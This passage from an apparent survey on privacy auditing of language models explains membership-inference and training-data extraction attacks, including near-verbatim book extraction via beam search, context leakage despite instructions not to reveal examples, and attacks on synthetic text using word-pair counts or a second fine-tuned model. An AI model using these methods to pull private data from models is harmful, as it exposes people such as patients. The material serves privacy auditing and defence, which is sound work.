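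None of the 713 texts could be extracted with meaningful probability. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, so its chance of extraction per attempt (q) was about 1 in 100,000. Some overlap between the tests would have been unsurprising, because the members that LiRA recognised best tended to be long, and earlier work had found that extractable text also tended to be long. The experiment is good evidence that a recognisable text need not be extractable. It is weaker evidence about whether extractable texts are recognisable, because the texts were chosen by LiRA score and a small model trained for one pass may have had very little to extract.

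Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared the tests in a setting where extraction is easier. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, with each detail appearing 1 to 50 times, and held out 1,000 similar ones. The attacker prompted the models with the text that came before each detail. Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B reproduced at least half of the details that appeared ten times, while Gemma 3 1B reached that level only at 50 repetitions. VaultGemma 1B, which was pretrained with differential privacy, never reached it. Scores that separated planted details from held-out ones did not reliably identify which planted details the model would reproduce.

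Much of a particular text can be extractable even when the average across texts is low. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and computed q, the probability of the window's second half given its first. They counted a passage as extracted if q was at least 0.001, the value in the worked example.

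Most of the models reproduced little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, which was trained on Books3, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from it. Yet 43% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* lay in passages that this model completed at least half the time, compared with 0.12% of the novel *Sandman Slim*.

The team then gave the model the first six tokens of *Harry Potter* and let it continue from its own output, 50 tokens at a time. They used beam search, a method that follows several likely continuations at once, and inserted the chapter headings themselves. This produced a nearly exact copy of the book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

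Both novels were in the training data, so a perfect membership test would give the same answer for both. Failing to extract *Sandman Slim* is therefore no evidence that the model was not trained on it.

### Membership scores as a filter

The tests are linked in practice because attackers have long used membership scores to sort through a model's output. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, measured how much the scores help. They used GPT-Neo 1.3B and 1,000 passages that each occur once in its training data, a large public text collection called the Pile. For each passage, they had the model generate 20 candidate endings of 50 tokens and used a score to pick the best one.

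Picking by likelihood alone was exactly right for 50.8% of the passages, and picking by Min-K%, the best membership score, was exactly right for 51.0%. Model size made a much larger difference. Likelihood alone was exactly right for 19.8% of passages on a 125-million-parameter model and 70.6% on a 6-billion-parameter model. All these rates are probably higher than an attacker would see elsewhere, because the benchmark's passages were chosen to be fairly easy to extract.

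Membership scores were more useful for deciding whether to trust the chosen ending. Likelihood distinguished correct choices from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.826. A score that compares the ending's log-probability with and without the true prefix raised the AUC to 0.879. At a 5% false positive rate, this score accepted 41% of the correct endings, compared with 37% for likelihood.

These AUCs are much higher than the near-chance results for simple scores on pretraining data, but the task is different. The "non-members" here are the model's own wrong guesses at a passage it trained on. A score can be good at separating these guesses from the real passage and still fail to distinguish a human-written letter in the training data from one outside it.

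Al Sahili and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on emails from the energy company Enron and tried to extract phone numbers. Of the numbers that appeared once, they recovered 33.5% from Llama 3.2 1B and 44.8% from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For numbers that appeared five times, the rates were 73.6% and 94.4%. Extraction was much less successful for Noor and colleagues, who had to repeat planted details ten times to recover half of them from the same Llama model. Different training settings may explain part of the gap. The Enron emails have also been public for many years, so the models may have memorised some of the numbers before fine-tuning.

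### Extraction from individual documents

Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, argues that privacy audits should count the documents that leak instead of averaging membership scores. He took 500 documents from the Pile, 300 with an email address and 200 with a phone number. For each document, he gave Pythia 6.9B the text just before the address or number and sampled 32 continuations. He then repeated the test with a prefix from elsewhere. He counted a leak only if the address or number appeared after its own prefix and not after the other one, to exclude strings that the model produces in any context.

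By this count, 83 of the 500 documents leaked (16.6%). The rate was 21.3% for email addresses and 9.5% for phone numbers. It was about three times as high in code and similar material (35.8%) as in prose (12.1%). It rose with model size, from 5.6% at 410 million parameters. Removing near-duplicate documents from the training data made no detectable difference at 2.8 billion parameters, although the model trained without them went through its smaller dataset about one and a half times.

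A membership test based on the same kind of sampling seemed to be of little use. On a separate set of documents, Maricato added the best sampling score to a word-counting classifier like those that exposed the flaws in membership benchmarks. This raised the AUC by 0.009, which was not statistically significant. He attributes this to training making a few continuations very probable and hardly affecting the rest, so the average barely changes.

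The 83 leaks are hard to attribute to training because a model can often guess an email address from a name and an employer that appear just before it. A prefix from an unrelated document removes those clues. Showing that training caused the leaks would also have required testing addresses from documents that the model had not trained on. A phone number is harder to guess because, even if the prefix reveals the area code, the seven unknown digits leave ten million possibilities.

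### When extraction proves membership

On the strict definition, extraction implies membership, but only because membership is part of the definition. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, point out that extraction involves both completing a text and verifying that it was in the training data. An attacker who sees only the completion has not verified membership, which the completion alone does not prove.

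Researchers tested how strongly a model's ability to complete a text indicates that the text was in its training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on web text and found the 50-token sequences that each model could complete from the first half. Then they deleted those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact matches, the new models still completed as many as 40% of the sequences. When they deleted every stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the new models completed about 1%.

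Near-duplicates that the exact filter had missed explained every surviving sequence that Liu and colleagues looked up. Under the strictest filter, the surviving sequences were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers also produced the effect deliberately by fine-tuning a model on up to 2,000 copies of a new text, each with about half its tokens randomly replaced. The model learned to complete the original text.

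Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that a near-copy in the training data should count as membership, because the model has seen the content. That removes most of the 40%, but predictable text remains a problem. They address it by running the same extraction test on similar texts that the model cannot have seen, and claiming memorisation only for probabilities higher than those texts reach.

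On Wikipedia passages, OLMo 2 32B completed 7.5% of ten-token endings from its training data and about 1.8% of those from articles written later. The model could therefore have produced roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions without training on the passage. This share is approximate because articles from different years differ in topic, as in the date-based membership benchmarks. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match from the later articles was text that was also in the training data.

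Extraction does not imply membership for the vaccination notice. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model trained on the notice, seeing the model generate the ending raises that probability only to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.29), or 50.8%. Extraction is strong evidence of membership only when the model would have been very unlikely to generate the text without training on it. This is usually true of long and distinctive passages, but it can also be true of a random seven-digit number. Extraction is no evidence of membership when the prompt already contains the text.

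Even strong evidence that a model memorised a passage may not show which document it learned the passage from. Cooper and colleagues found that Phi 4, a model not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages from one of them. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible, that the model had very likely learned from other sources. In the same way, a diagnosis extracted from the hospital's model might come from the patient's own letter or from a colleague's reply that quoted it. The patient is equally exposed either way, but the extraction alone doesn't prove that the letter was in the training data.

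Comparison with unseen text also finds real cases like the organ tuner's letter. For *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used a later book by the same author as the control. After they removed quotations from older sources, no passage of the control had a probability above 10⁻²¹ under Llama 3.1 70B. Passages above that level covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, which is good evidence that the model had memorised them. Only 12.3% of the book lay in passages that an attacker could expect to extract within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take almost seven times the age of the universe.

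## Inferring membership from synthetic text alone

Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on its letters, keeps the model on its own computers and publishes 10,000 new letters sampled from it. An attacker must then use only the synthetic letters to infer whether the heron keeper's letter was in the training data. The best possible attack on those letters cannot do better than the best possible attack on the model.

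An attacker who has the model can use any attack designed for the synthetic corpus. They can give the model the hospital's prompts, sample another corpus of the same size, and run the attack on that. The new letters differ from the published ones, but they come from the same probability distribution, so the attack has the same true and false positive rates. Access to the model is therefore at least as useful as access to the text. It may be much more useful, because the attacker can also choose other prompts and read exact probabilities.

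Meeus and colleagues make this argument about their own attacks, and a general theorem supports it. In *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Dong, Roth and Su (2019) use a trade-off function to describe how hard it is to tell two datasets apart from a procedure's output. For each false positive rate, the function gives the smallest share of members an attacker must miss. The paper proves that processing the output, for example by sampling letters from a finished model, never lowers this function.

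### Limits of the argument

The argument compares ideal attacks, which nobody knows how to carry out on a language model. Practical attacks can rank differently. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) presents an attack that prompts a model with the start of a text, collects many continuations and measures how much they overlap with the real ending. On several benchmarks, it matched or beat leading attacks that had access to the model's internals, so those attacks must have left some of the available information unused. But the attacker here chooses the prompts, which somebody with a fixed corpus of published letters cannot do.

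The argument also requires the private letters to influence the text only through the model's weights, which is not the case if the hospital puts letters in the model's context. *InvisibleInk* (2025), a method for generating text with differential privacy, uses a prompt that contains a real patient's discharge summary and asks for a fictional one. If the hospital used such a prompt without the method's protections, the output could repeat the patient's story even though the weights contained no trace of it.

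Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, showed that outputs can reveal what is in the context. They placed a canary, such as a random string of hexadecimal characters, among the private examples in a prompt with a probability of one half. They then asked the system a question designed to produce one answer if the canary was present and another if it was absent. From the answers, they could often tell whether the canary was there, even when the system was instructed not to reveal its examples. Their attacker could ask questions, but the rewriting experiment by Amin and colleagues, described earlier, shows that a fixed set of published texts can also leak the context used to generate them.

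Filtering can also invalidate the argument. If the hospital deletes every synthetic letter that closely resembles a real one, the deletions depend on the private letters, so the published corpus may contain information that the model alone does not.

### Counting word pairs and finding the nearest texts

Meeus and colleagues measured how much of a model's membership signal carries over to its synthetic text. They used about 43,000 labelled film review excerpts from SST-2 and 120,000 news articles from AG News. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA for one pass over each dataset, using prompts that stated only the label, for example that the next sentence had a positive sentiment. They then used the same prompts to sample as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

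The synthetic text was good enough to use as training data. A classifier trained on the synthetic film reviews judged the sentiment of real reviews correctly 91.5% of the time, compared with 92.3% for one trained on real reviews.

For each experiment, the team prepared 1,000 canaries and flipped a coin for each to decide whether to include it. They inserted 12 copies of each chosen canary. Some canaries were ordinary records held back from the same collection. Others were unusual texts that Mistral-7B had generated, with a perplexity of about 250.

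Their first attack fits a two-word frequency model, or bigram model, to the synthetic corpus. It estimates the probability that one word follows another as

P(second word | first word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the first word + V),

where V is the number of distinct words in the corpus. Adding 1 to each count prevents a single unseen pair from making the probability of the whole text zero. The attacker multiplies these probabilities over all the successive pairs in the target record.

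Suppose the hospital's synthetic letters contain 10,000 distinct words, and "tame" occurs 40 times. If "herons" never follows it, the pair gets a probability of 1/10,040, or about 0.0001. If "herons" follows it three times, the probability is 4/10,040, or about 0.0004. Based on that pair alone, the heron letter is about four times as probable under the corpus with three occurrences as under the one with none.

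The other attack finds the 25 synthetic texts most similar to the target and averages their similarity to it. Meeus and colleagues tried two measures of similarity, one based on overlap in wording and one on closeness in meaning.

Both attacks need calibration, because a record full of stock phrases will resemble the synthetic corpus whether or not the model trained on it. The team fine-tuned four reference models on the same private data, including each canary in the training data of two of them, and generated a synthetic corpus from each model. Following a simplified version of RMIA, they divided each canary's score on the target corpus by its average score on the four reference corpora. This calibration requires the whole private dataset apart from the canaries, which an outsider will rarely have but a hospital auditing its own release will.

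The attacks had these AUCs:

| Canaries | Model's probabilities | Word pairs in the text | Nearest texts by wording | Nearest texts by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, ordinary | 0.911 | 0.741 | 0.602 | 0.586 |
| SST-2, unusual | 0.999 | 0.620 | 0.547 | 0.530 |
| AG News, ordinary | 0.993 | 0.676 | 0.590 | 0.565 |
| AG News, unusual | 0.996 | 0.654 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

In every row, counting word pairs worked better than looking for similar texts. Pairs also worked better than single words or longer sequences in a separate comparison on the unusual SST-2 canaries, where the AUC was 0.415 for single words, 0.616 for pairs, 0.581 for sequences of three and 0.530 for sequences of four. Single words carry too little information about a particular record, while most longer sequences never occur in the synthetic corpus.

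The advantage of attacking the model rather than its synthetic text depends heavily on the record. At a false positive rate of 1%, the model attack identified 14.8% of the ordinary SST-2 canaries and the word-pair attack 10.4%, so withholding the model gave those records little extra protection. For the unusual canaries, the rates were 97.2% and 4.2%. Length may explain part of this difference, because the ordinary SST-2 canaries had 30 words and the unusual ones had 50, and models tend to memorise longer texts better. On AG News, where both kinds had 50 words, the model attack identified more than 94% of each kind and the word-pair attack about 5%.

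The team also measured the gap by varying the number of copies of each canary. On SST-2, a canary inserted 16 times was about as exposed through the synthetic text as a canary inserted twice was through the model. At low false positive rates, it was only about as exposed as one inserted once. The results on AG News were similar, so under these conditions a record needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as exposed through the text as through the model.

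The two attacks also differed on which canaries were most exposed. Their scores correlated at only 0.20 on SST-2 and 0.23 on AG News, and some canaries that scored low on the model attack scored high on the text attack. This is compatible with the information argument, since both attacks fall short of the ideal. But it means the hospital cannot use a model attack to list the patients whose letters are most exposed in its synthetic corpus.

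### Why very unusual records vanish from the text

An attack on synthetic text can succeed only if training on the record changes the model and that change affects what the model generates from ordinary prompts. More unusual records change the model more, but if a record is too unusual, the change no longer affects the generated text.

Suppose training on the heron letter raises the chance that a synthetic letter mentions tame herons from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. In a corpus of 10,000 letters, the expected number of mentions rises from one to ten, which is easy to notice. But the ending of the organ tuner's letter will not appear in the corpus, even though training made it 10²⁰ times as probable.

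Meeus and colleagues found this pattern when they raised the canaries' perplexity to that of random tokens. The AUC of the model attack rose throughout, while that of the text attack rose at first and then fell close to 0.5, even though they had inserted four times as many copies for the text attack. A hospital that planted random strings in its letters and then searched for their influence on the synthetic corpus would therefore get a reassuring result, whether or not the corpus leaked information about its patients' letters.

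The team tried to design canaries that a model would both memorise and reproduce. They took the opening of a real record and had Mistral-7B write an unusual ending. A hospital's canary could begin by thanking a colleague for referring the patient, then describe the eleven herons. The trained model often generates such openings anyway, and each time it may continue with something from the memorised ending.

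They kept the perplexity of the whole canary at about 31, inserted 16 copies and varied the length of the ordinary opening. The word-pair attack had these AUCs:

| Ordinary opening | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.673 | 0.692 |
| 10 words | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| 20 words | 0.725 | 0.716 |
| 30 words | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Whole record | 0.741 | 0.676 |

The best mixed canary had a higher AUC than either extreme on both datasets, but the evidence for the design is modest. With about 500 members and 500 non-members, a difference as small as 0.760 versus 0.741 could easily be due to chance. On AG News, a ten-word opening did worse than no opening. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack recognised the most members with wholly ordinary canaries on SST-2 (10.1%) and with wholly generated ones on AG News (8.9%). The evidence against using random strings is much stronger than the evidence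 for any particular length of opening.

### Leakage without copying

The synthetic corpora contained very little copied text. Meeus and colleagues counted how many of the word sequences in each 50-word canary also occurred somewhere in a synthetic corpus of about 685,000 words. They compared corpora from reference models trained with the canary and without it. These were the average counts for SST-2:

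| Length of sequence | Trained with the canary | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| 2 words | 29.6 | 28.0 |
| 4 words | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 8 words | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A 50-word canary has 49 word pairs, and training on it 16 times added fewer than two of them to the synthetic corpus on average. The number of pairs found in the corpus varied much more from canary to canary, with a standard deviation of more than five. The raw count for one canary is therefore weak evidence of membership, and the attack works only because it also considers how often each pair occurs and compares the result with the reference corpora.

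The canary that the attack identified most confidently, an extreme case, contained a passage about a romantic comedy followed by a photo agency's web caption twice in a row. The doubled caption also appeared in the synthetic corpus, but the longest string the canary shared with any synthetic text was 52 of its 296 characters.

None of the four reference corpora contained the doubled caption, although two of the reference models had trained on the same canary. The canary's average loss under the word-pair model was 7.59 for the target corpus and 8.18 to 8.21 for the reference corpora. Whether a record leaves a visible trace can therefore depend on chance in training and sampling, so finding no trace in one synthetic corpus is weak evidence that another will contain none.

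The canary that the attack most confidently classified as a non-member shows how the evidence can spread over many common word pairs. Its longest shared string was 26 to 30 characters in the corpora for which the team reports a length. That length differed little between models that had trained on the canary and models that had not, so a search for copied sentences would not have helped. But its word-pair loss was lower in the two reference corpora whose models had trained on it (7.73 and 7.80) than in the other two (7.99 and 8.27). In the target corpus the loss was 8.30, and the attack correctly concluded that the target model had not trained on the canary.

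### Training a second model on the synthetic text

If the signal consists of many small shifts in wording, a model that detects more than word pairs should find more of it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore fine-tune a second language model on the synthetic text and attack that one. Their audit has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a public model on the private data, with canaries mixed in.
2. Sample a synthetic corpus from the fine-tuned model.
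3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the public model on the synthetic corpus. This copy is the attack model.
4. Score each canary by its log-probability under the attack model minus its log-probability under the public model.

If a canary influenced the synthetic text, training a model on that text should slightly raise the probability the model assigns to the canary, even if the text repeats no part of it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this may be related to "subliminal learning", in which a model trained on another model's output picks up the other model's preferences from text on unrelated subjects.

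According to the paper's main description and appendix, the attack model in the third step trains on the 100,000 synthetic texts. The pseudocode also lists the canaries as an input to this step, but training on them would make the step meaningless. The results fit the main description, because a model trained directly on ten copies of every canary should have recognised nearly all of them, and the paper's attack model did not.

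This audit has the practical advantage of examining the corpus the hospital intends to publish. It requires no extra reference models or synthetic corpora, but it does require training another large model. That training took about 128 chip-hours in the main experiment, compared with 800 for generating the synthetic text.

### The measure μ

Mitchell and colleagues summarise an attack's success with μ, a parameter that Dong and colleagues introduced for a form of differential privacy. μ is the distance between the centres of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. One curve represents non-members' scores and the other represents members' scores. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if deciding whether a record was in the data is at least as hard as deciding which curve a single number came from.

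An auditor can convert an attack's measured error rates into the same units:

μ = Φ⁻¹(TPR) − Φ⁻¹(FPR).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. If an attack recognises 75% of members at a false positive rate of 25%, the two terms are 0.67 and −0.67, so μ is about 1.35. Guessing gives a μ of zero. If the scores really do follow two such curves, μ also determines the measures used so far:

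| μ | Members recognised at a 1% false positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 9% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.98 |

Dong and colleagues consider a guarantee of μ = 0.5 reasonably private, 1 borderline and 3 basically non-private. These descriptions apply to guarantees, which limit every possible attack. A μ measured in an audit describes only the attack that the auditor tried, so a low value may just mean that the attack was weak.

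Mitchell and colleagues calculate μ at many thresholds and report the largest value, ignoring thresholds that put fewer than 30 canaries on either side. Because they take the largest difference in either direction, even a useless attack will usually score a little above zero. With 3,000 canaries in the training data and 3,000 outside it, a perfect attack scores 7.17 under their method.

### Canaries for the Enron emails

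The main experiment used the Enron emails, which were private correspondence before a federal investigation made them public. Mitchell and colleagues replaced 6.4% of the roughly 466,000 training emails with ten copies of each of the 3,000 canaries. They then used LoRA to fine-tune Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 for one pass over the data, and sampled 100,000 synthetic emails from the model.

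They generated most of their canaries by asking a version of Gemma for realistic internal emails from an American energy company around the year 2000, at various temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model chooses unlikely words. Two words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1 have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 at a temperature of 2. At 0.8, the canaries read like normal office emails. At 2, they began sensibly but drifted into fragments, and at 3 they looked almost random.

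These canaries require only a general description of the private data, so a hospital could generate them from one paragraph describing its letters. The mixed canaries of Meeus and colleagues, by contrast, require real records for their openings.

How unusual a canary should be depends on how much the model can learn during fine-tuning. In tests on the one-billion-parameter Gemma model, Mitchell and colleagues varied the rank of LoRA, which sets the number of additional weights. At a rank of 4, the canaries easiest to detect from the model were those generated at temperatures of 0.8 and 1. At a rank of 64, the best temperature was 2. When they trained all the weights, even canaries made of random tokens could be detected almost perfectly.

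An audit that uses the wrong canaries can miss a privacy leak. In another test on the smaller model, the team inserted each canary only once and added a little noise during training, too little to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. The generated canaries produced a μ above 1.35, but random tokens, filled-in templates and real emails did not.

Canaries can also reduce the quality of the final release if they remain in its training data. Mitchell and colleagues recommend auditing the same training run that produces the release, but many copies of high-temperature canaries made their model worse at predicting real emails. Most of the generated canaries also somewhat reduced the quality of the synthetic emails. They expect these effects to shrink with fewer copies.

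### What the second model found in the synthetic emails

The second model detected far more than the word-pair attack did. These are the results for canaries inserted ten times:

| Canaries | μ from word pairs | μ from the second model | Members the second model recognised at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.20 | 0.61 | 2.4% |
| Real Enron emails | 0.23 | 1.45 | 12.3% |
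| Real opening, unusual ending | 0.27 | 2.04 | 17.2% |
| Generated at temperature 0.8 | 0.13 | 1.87 | 17.2% |
| Generated at temperature 1 | 0.23 | 2.23 | 18.0% |
| Generated at temperature 2 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 32.7% |
| Generated at temperature 3 | 0.18 | 2.52 | 24.3% |

The word-pair attack was barely better than guessing, identifying at most 1.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. But this version was weaker than the one Meeus and colleagues used, because it had no reference corpora to correct for canaries that were easy to predict anyway. The second model's score makes this correction by subtracting the public model's log-probability, which may explain some of the second model's advantage. Adding reference runs would probably strengthen both attacks.

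The μ values also need careful interpretation. With two ideal bell curves, a μ of 2.5 would let an attacker recognise about 57% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, but the actual figure for the temperature-2 canaries was 32.7%, so the largest μ must have come from a different threshold. The team also took the highest μ reached at any point during the attack model's training, and a real attacker would not know when to stop training.

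Canaries made of random tokens were again the hardest to detect from synthetic text. The temperature-3 canaries were much easier to detect, although they looked almost as chaotic, so perplexity alone does not determine whether a canary can be detected this way. Gemma generated each of their tokens based on the preceding ones, which may have made them easier for a fine-tuned Gemma to learn and reproduce.

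With three copies of each canary instead of ten, most of the signal disappeared. The highest μ was 0.70, for canaries generated at a temperature of 0.8, and the lowest was 0.26, for those generated at a temperature of 3. At a false positive rate of 1%, the attack recognised no more than 2.8% of any type. The most natural canaries were now the easiest to detect, perhaps because three copies were too few for the model to learn to reproduce the stranger ones.

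Despite these results, a patient with only one letter may be at risk. Sun and colleagues applied versions of the attacks by Meeus and colleagues to atypical real records inserted only once into much smaller datasets. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 to 0.71 on text from a model fine-tuned without differential privacy.

### Reconstructing canaries from synthetic text

Mitchell and colleagues also used the second model to reconstruct text. As in their attacks on the fine-tuned model, they gave it 50 tokens of a canary and it had to produce the next ten. They counted an attempt as successful if the result was within a set number of edits of the real continuation, with limits ranging from zero to five.

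Some continuations are easy to guess, so the team subtracted the number of successes on canaries held out of the training data. If the second model completed 300 of the 3,000 inserted canaries and 20 of the 3,000 held-out ones, the "reconstruction lift" would be 280.

Using the synthetic text improved the results substantially. Someone who had the opening of an email and the published synthetic emails could sometimes recover the next words without access to the model trained on the original. Canaries generated at a temperature of 0.8 were the easiest to reconstruct, while higher temperatures worked better for membership inference. The team's attacks on the fine-tuned model had shown a similar difference.

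The experiment made reconstruction easier than it would be for most real records. Canaries made up 6.4% of the training emails and shared a prompt with the real emails. If the fine-tuned model had reproduced its training mix exactly, about 6,400 of the 100,000 synthetic emails would have been canaries, or roughly two for each one inserted. A single patient's letter among 10,000 would have much less influence on a synthetic corpus. The experiment still shows that withholding the real records is not enough to make generated text safe.

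### How much protection remains

The second model narrows but does not close the gap between attacks on text and attacks on the model. When Mitchell and colleagues attacked the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B directly, they recognised the highest-temperature canaries perfectly, which corresponds to a μ of 7.17. Attacking the synthetic emails instead gave a μ of about 2.5 for the same canaries. They conclude that releasing only the text, not the model, gave significant protection in this setting.

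Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap is permanent. Some information about the private data is lost when the hospital samples a limited number of letters, and no attack on those letters can recover it. The rest of the gap exists because current attacks are imperfect, as the word-pair attack's poor results on the Enron emails illustrate. The information argument limits how well an attack on the text can do, but it doesn't set a minimum gap between attacks on the text and attacks on the model.

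The amount of published text also matters. With enough samples, an attacker could estimate the probabilities of the model's outputs for the hospital's prompts as precisely as needed. Meeus and colleagues found that their word-pair attack became more accurate as they gave it more synthetic text, while the nearest-text attacks barely improved. Mitchell and colleagues tested only one corpus size. If the hospital publishes a new batch of letters from the same model every year, it should audit all the batches together, because an attacker can combine them.

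## Counting leaked details against a control group

Attacks that count word pairs or train a second model give each record a score. A hospital about to publish synthetic letters may want something more concrete, such as a list of the patients whose phone numbers appear in them. In the simplest audit, software extracts identifying details and long phrases from the private letters, then searches the synthetic letters for them.

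Ramesh, Smolyak and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTextEval*, present a toolkit that reports what percentage of the private data's distinct identifying details reappear in the synthetic text. When they fine-tuned a model on European court cases, 50.3% reappeared, compared with 48.5% under differentially private training at an epsilon of 8. For hospital notes, the figures were 4.8% and 3.8%.

Ramesh and colleagues think the court figures are high because the collection has only 1,268 cases. But judgments from one court are likely to share judges, places and dates, so some of these details might have appeared even if the model had never trained on the case they came from, and the percentage doesn't show how many.

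### Matches that happen by chance

Suppose all 10,000 of the hospital's patients have phone numbers in the same area code. A generator that has had no access to the patients' letters writes 10,000 synthetic letters and puts a random number from that area code in each. The seven digits after the area code allow ten million possible numbers, so each invented one has a one in a thousand chance of belonging to a patient. An auditor should expect to find about ten patients' real phone numbers in the release, even though nothing has leaked.

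Amin and colleagues use the term "phantom disclosure" for a match between the generator's output and a record it never used. They suggest several causes. A model may learn from the used records which area codes are common, and so produce other people's numbers by chance more often. It may have learned the format of phone numbers before it was given any private data. The supposedly unused record may also have been in the web data used for pretraining.

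Guessing is especially easy when the surrounding text contains clues. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model the text that came before email addresses and phone numbers in its training data. The model completed 527 email addresses, about 1% of those tested. By their measure of overlap, the prompt already contained 90% of the address on average when the model succeeded and 50% when it failed. Many of the 118 phone numbers it completed followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two.

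Luo and colleagues therefore count only completions with little overlap, and almost none remain. This removes easy guesses, but it may also discard addresses that the model had memorised and could have guessed anyway.

Searches for copied phrases also find coincidences. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) compares every ten-word phrase in a synthetic corpus with 63,142 real case notes. It found 17 matches, including stock phrases about voicemails and meetings, and five of the 17 were the same phrase about bus passes. Other audits count only text that looks like personal information. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports such text in 0.5% to 1.2% of synthetic samples but cautions that not all of it reflects real leakage.

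A phantom disclosure can still do harm, because a reader who finds a real person's phone number in synthetic letters from an HIV clinic may wrongly conclude that the person is a patient there. The hospital may want to remove such matches, but they are not evidence that its generator leaks.

### Distance to the closest record

Another common audit measures how similar the synthetic records are to the real ones. Many leading companies rely on such scores, according to *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023). The best known is the distance to the closest record (DCR), which measures how far each synthetic record is from the nearest record in the training data.

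Small distances are ambiguous for the same reason as raw counts. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) points out that a synthetic record in a crowded region will be close to some real record even if the generator never saw that one. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) trained six generators on tables of personal data without holding out any rows. They grouped the synthetic rows into clusters and counted how many cluster centres were very close to a real row. For two of the generators, roughly 45% to 60% of the centres were that close on two of the tables, which they interpret as leakage. Without held-out rows, however, nobody can tell how much of this closeness comes from training on those people and how much from many people having similar ages and jobs.

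Some versions of DCR do use held-out records. The auditor measures how far the synthetic records are from the training data, then does the same for the held-out real records. The usual test compares the fifth percentile of each set of distances, and the release passes if the synthetic records' value is at least as large as the held-out records' value.

In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) found that releases can pass this test and still leak badly. They studied tabular data, in which each record is a row of values such as age, occupation and country. They tested three older kinds of generator on three datasets, and in seven of the nine combinations every synthetic dataset passed. They then ran a membership attack that trains 1,000 models for each target record, half with the record and half without it. In one combination they attacked 1,000 records, and the AUC was at least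 0.6 for 200 of them and at least 0.8 for 54.

For example, a census dataset contained only one person whose country of origin was "Holland-Netherlands". That value appeared in the synthetic data 92% of the time when the generator trained on the person's row, and never when the row was missing. Anyone who saw it in the release could be almost certain that the person was in the training data, yet all the synthetic datasets passed. DCR gives one unusual value little weight among many ordinary ones, and the synthetic rows that contained it were not even the closest to the person's real row.

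The heron keeper's letter could leak in the same way. A synthetic letter about a different patient, with a different illness, might mention eleven tame herons and still be far from the original by any measure of overall similarity.

The DCR test also makes an unhelpful comparison. It checks whether synthetic records are closer to the training data than other real records are, which would be an unusually severe failure. A more direct test would check whether the release resembles the records used to make it more than it resembles equivalent records that were left out.

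### Splitting the records at random

Amin and colleagues build their audit around that comparison, in the manner of a controlled experiment. For the hospital, it would go like this:

1. Toss a coin for each letter to decide whether to use it or hold it out.
2. Generate the synthetic letters from the used half only.
3. List the details that occur in just one letter in the whole collection.
4. Search the synthetic letters for these details.
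5. Count the matches with used letters and with held-out letters, and test whether the used letters have too many.

If patients had several letters each, the hospital should toss one coin per patient rather than one per letter. Otherwise a detail leaked from a used letter could also match the same patient's held-out letter, and a real leak would look like a coincidence.

The third step combines both halves so that the list does not depend on the coin tosses. Each detail on the list belongs to one letter, and so to one half. If the generator learned nothing from the letters, each match is equally likely to involve a used letter or a held-out one, whatever produced the match. The auditor therefore does not have to decide which matches were lucky guesses.

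The audit can search for several kinds of detail. For identifiers such as names and account numbers, Amin and colleagues use a commercial detection tool from Google. For copied text, they list every sequence of 11 to 20 words. For paraphrases, they convert each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep the 5% of records that are least like their neighbours. They then measure how similar each one is to the closest synthetic record. This produces a score instead of a count, so they report an AUC for how well the score separates used records from held-out ones.

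### The test and the bound on epsilon

Let dᵢ be the number of matched details in record i. The test statistic is the number of matches with used records:

T = sum of dᵢ over the used records.

If the coin selects each record with probability p, and the release does not depend on the records, T should be about p times the total number of matches. The audit allows for chance with a margin

t = √(½ × sum of dᵢ² × ln(1/α)),

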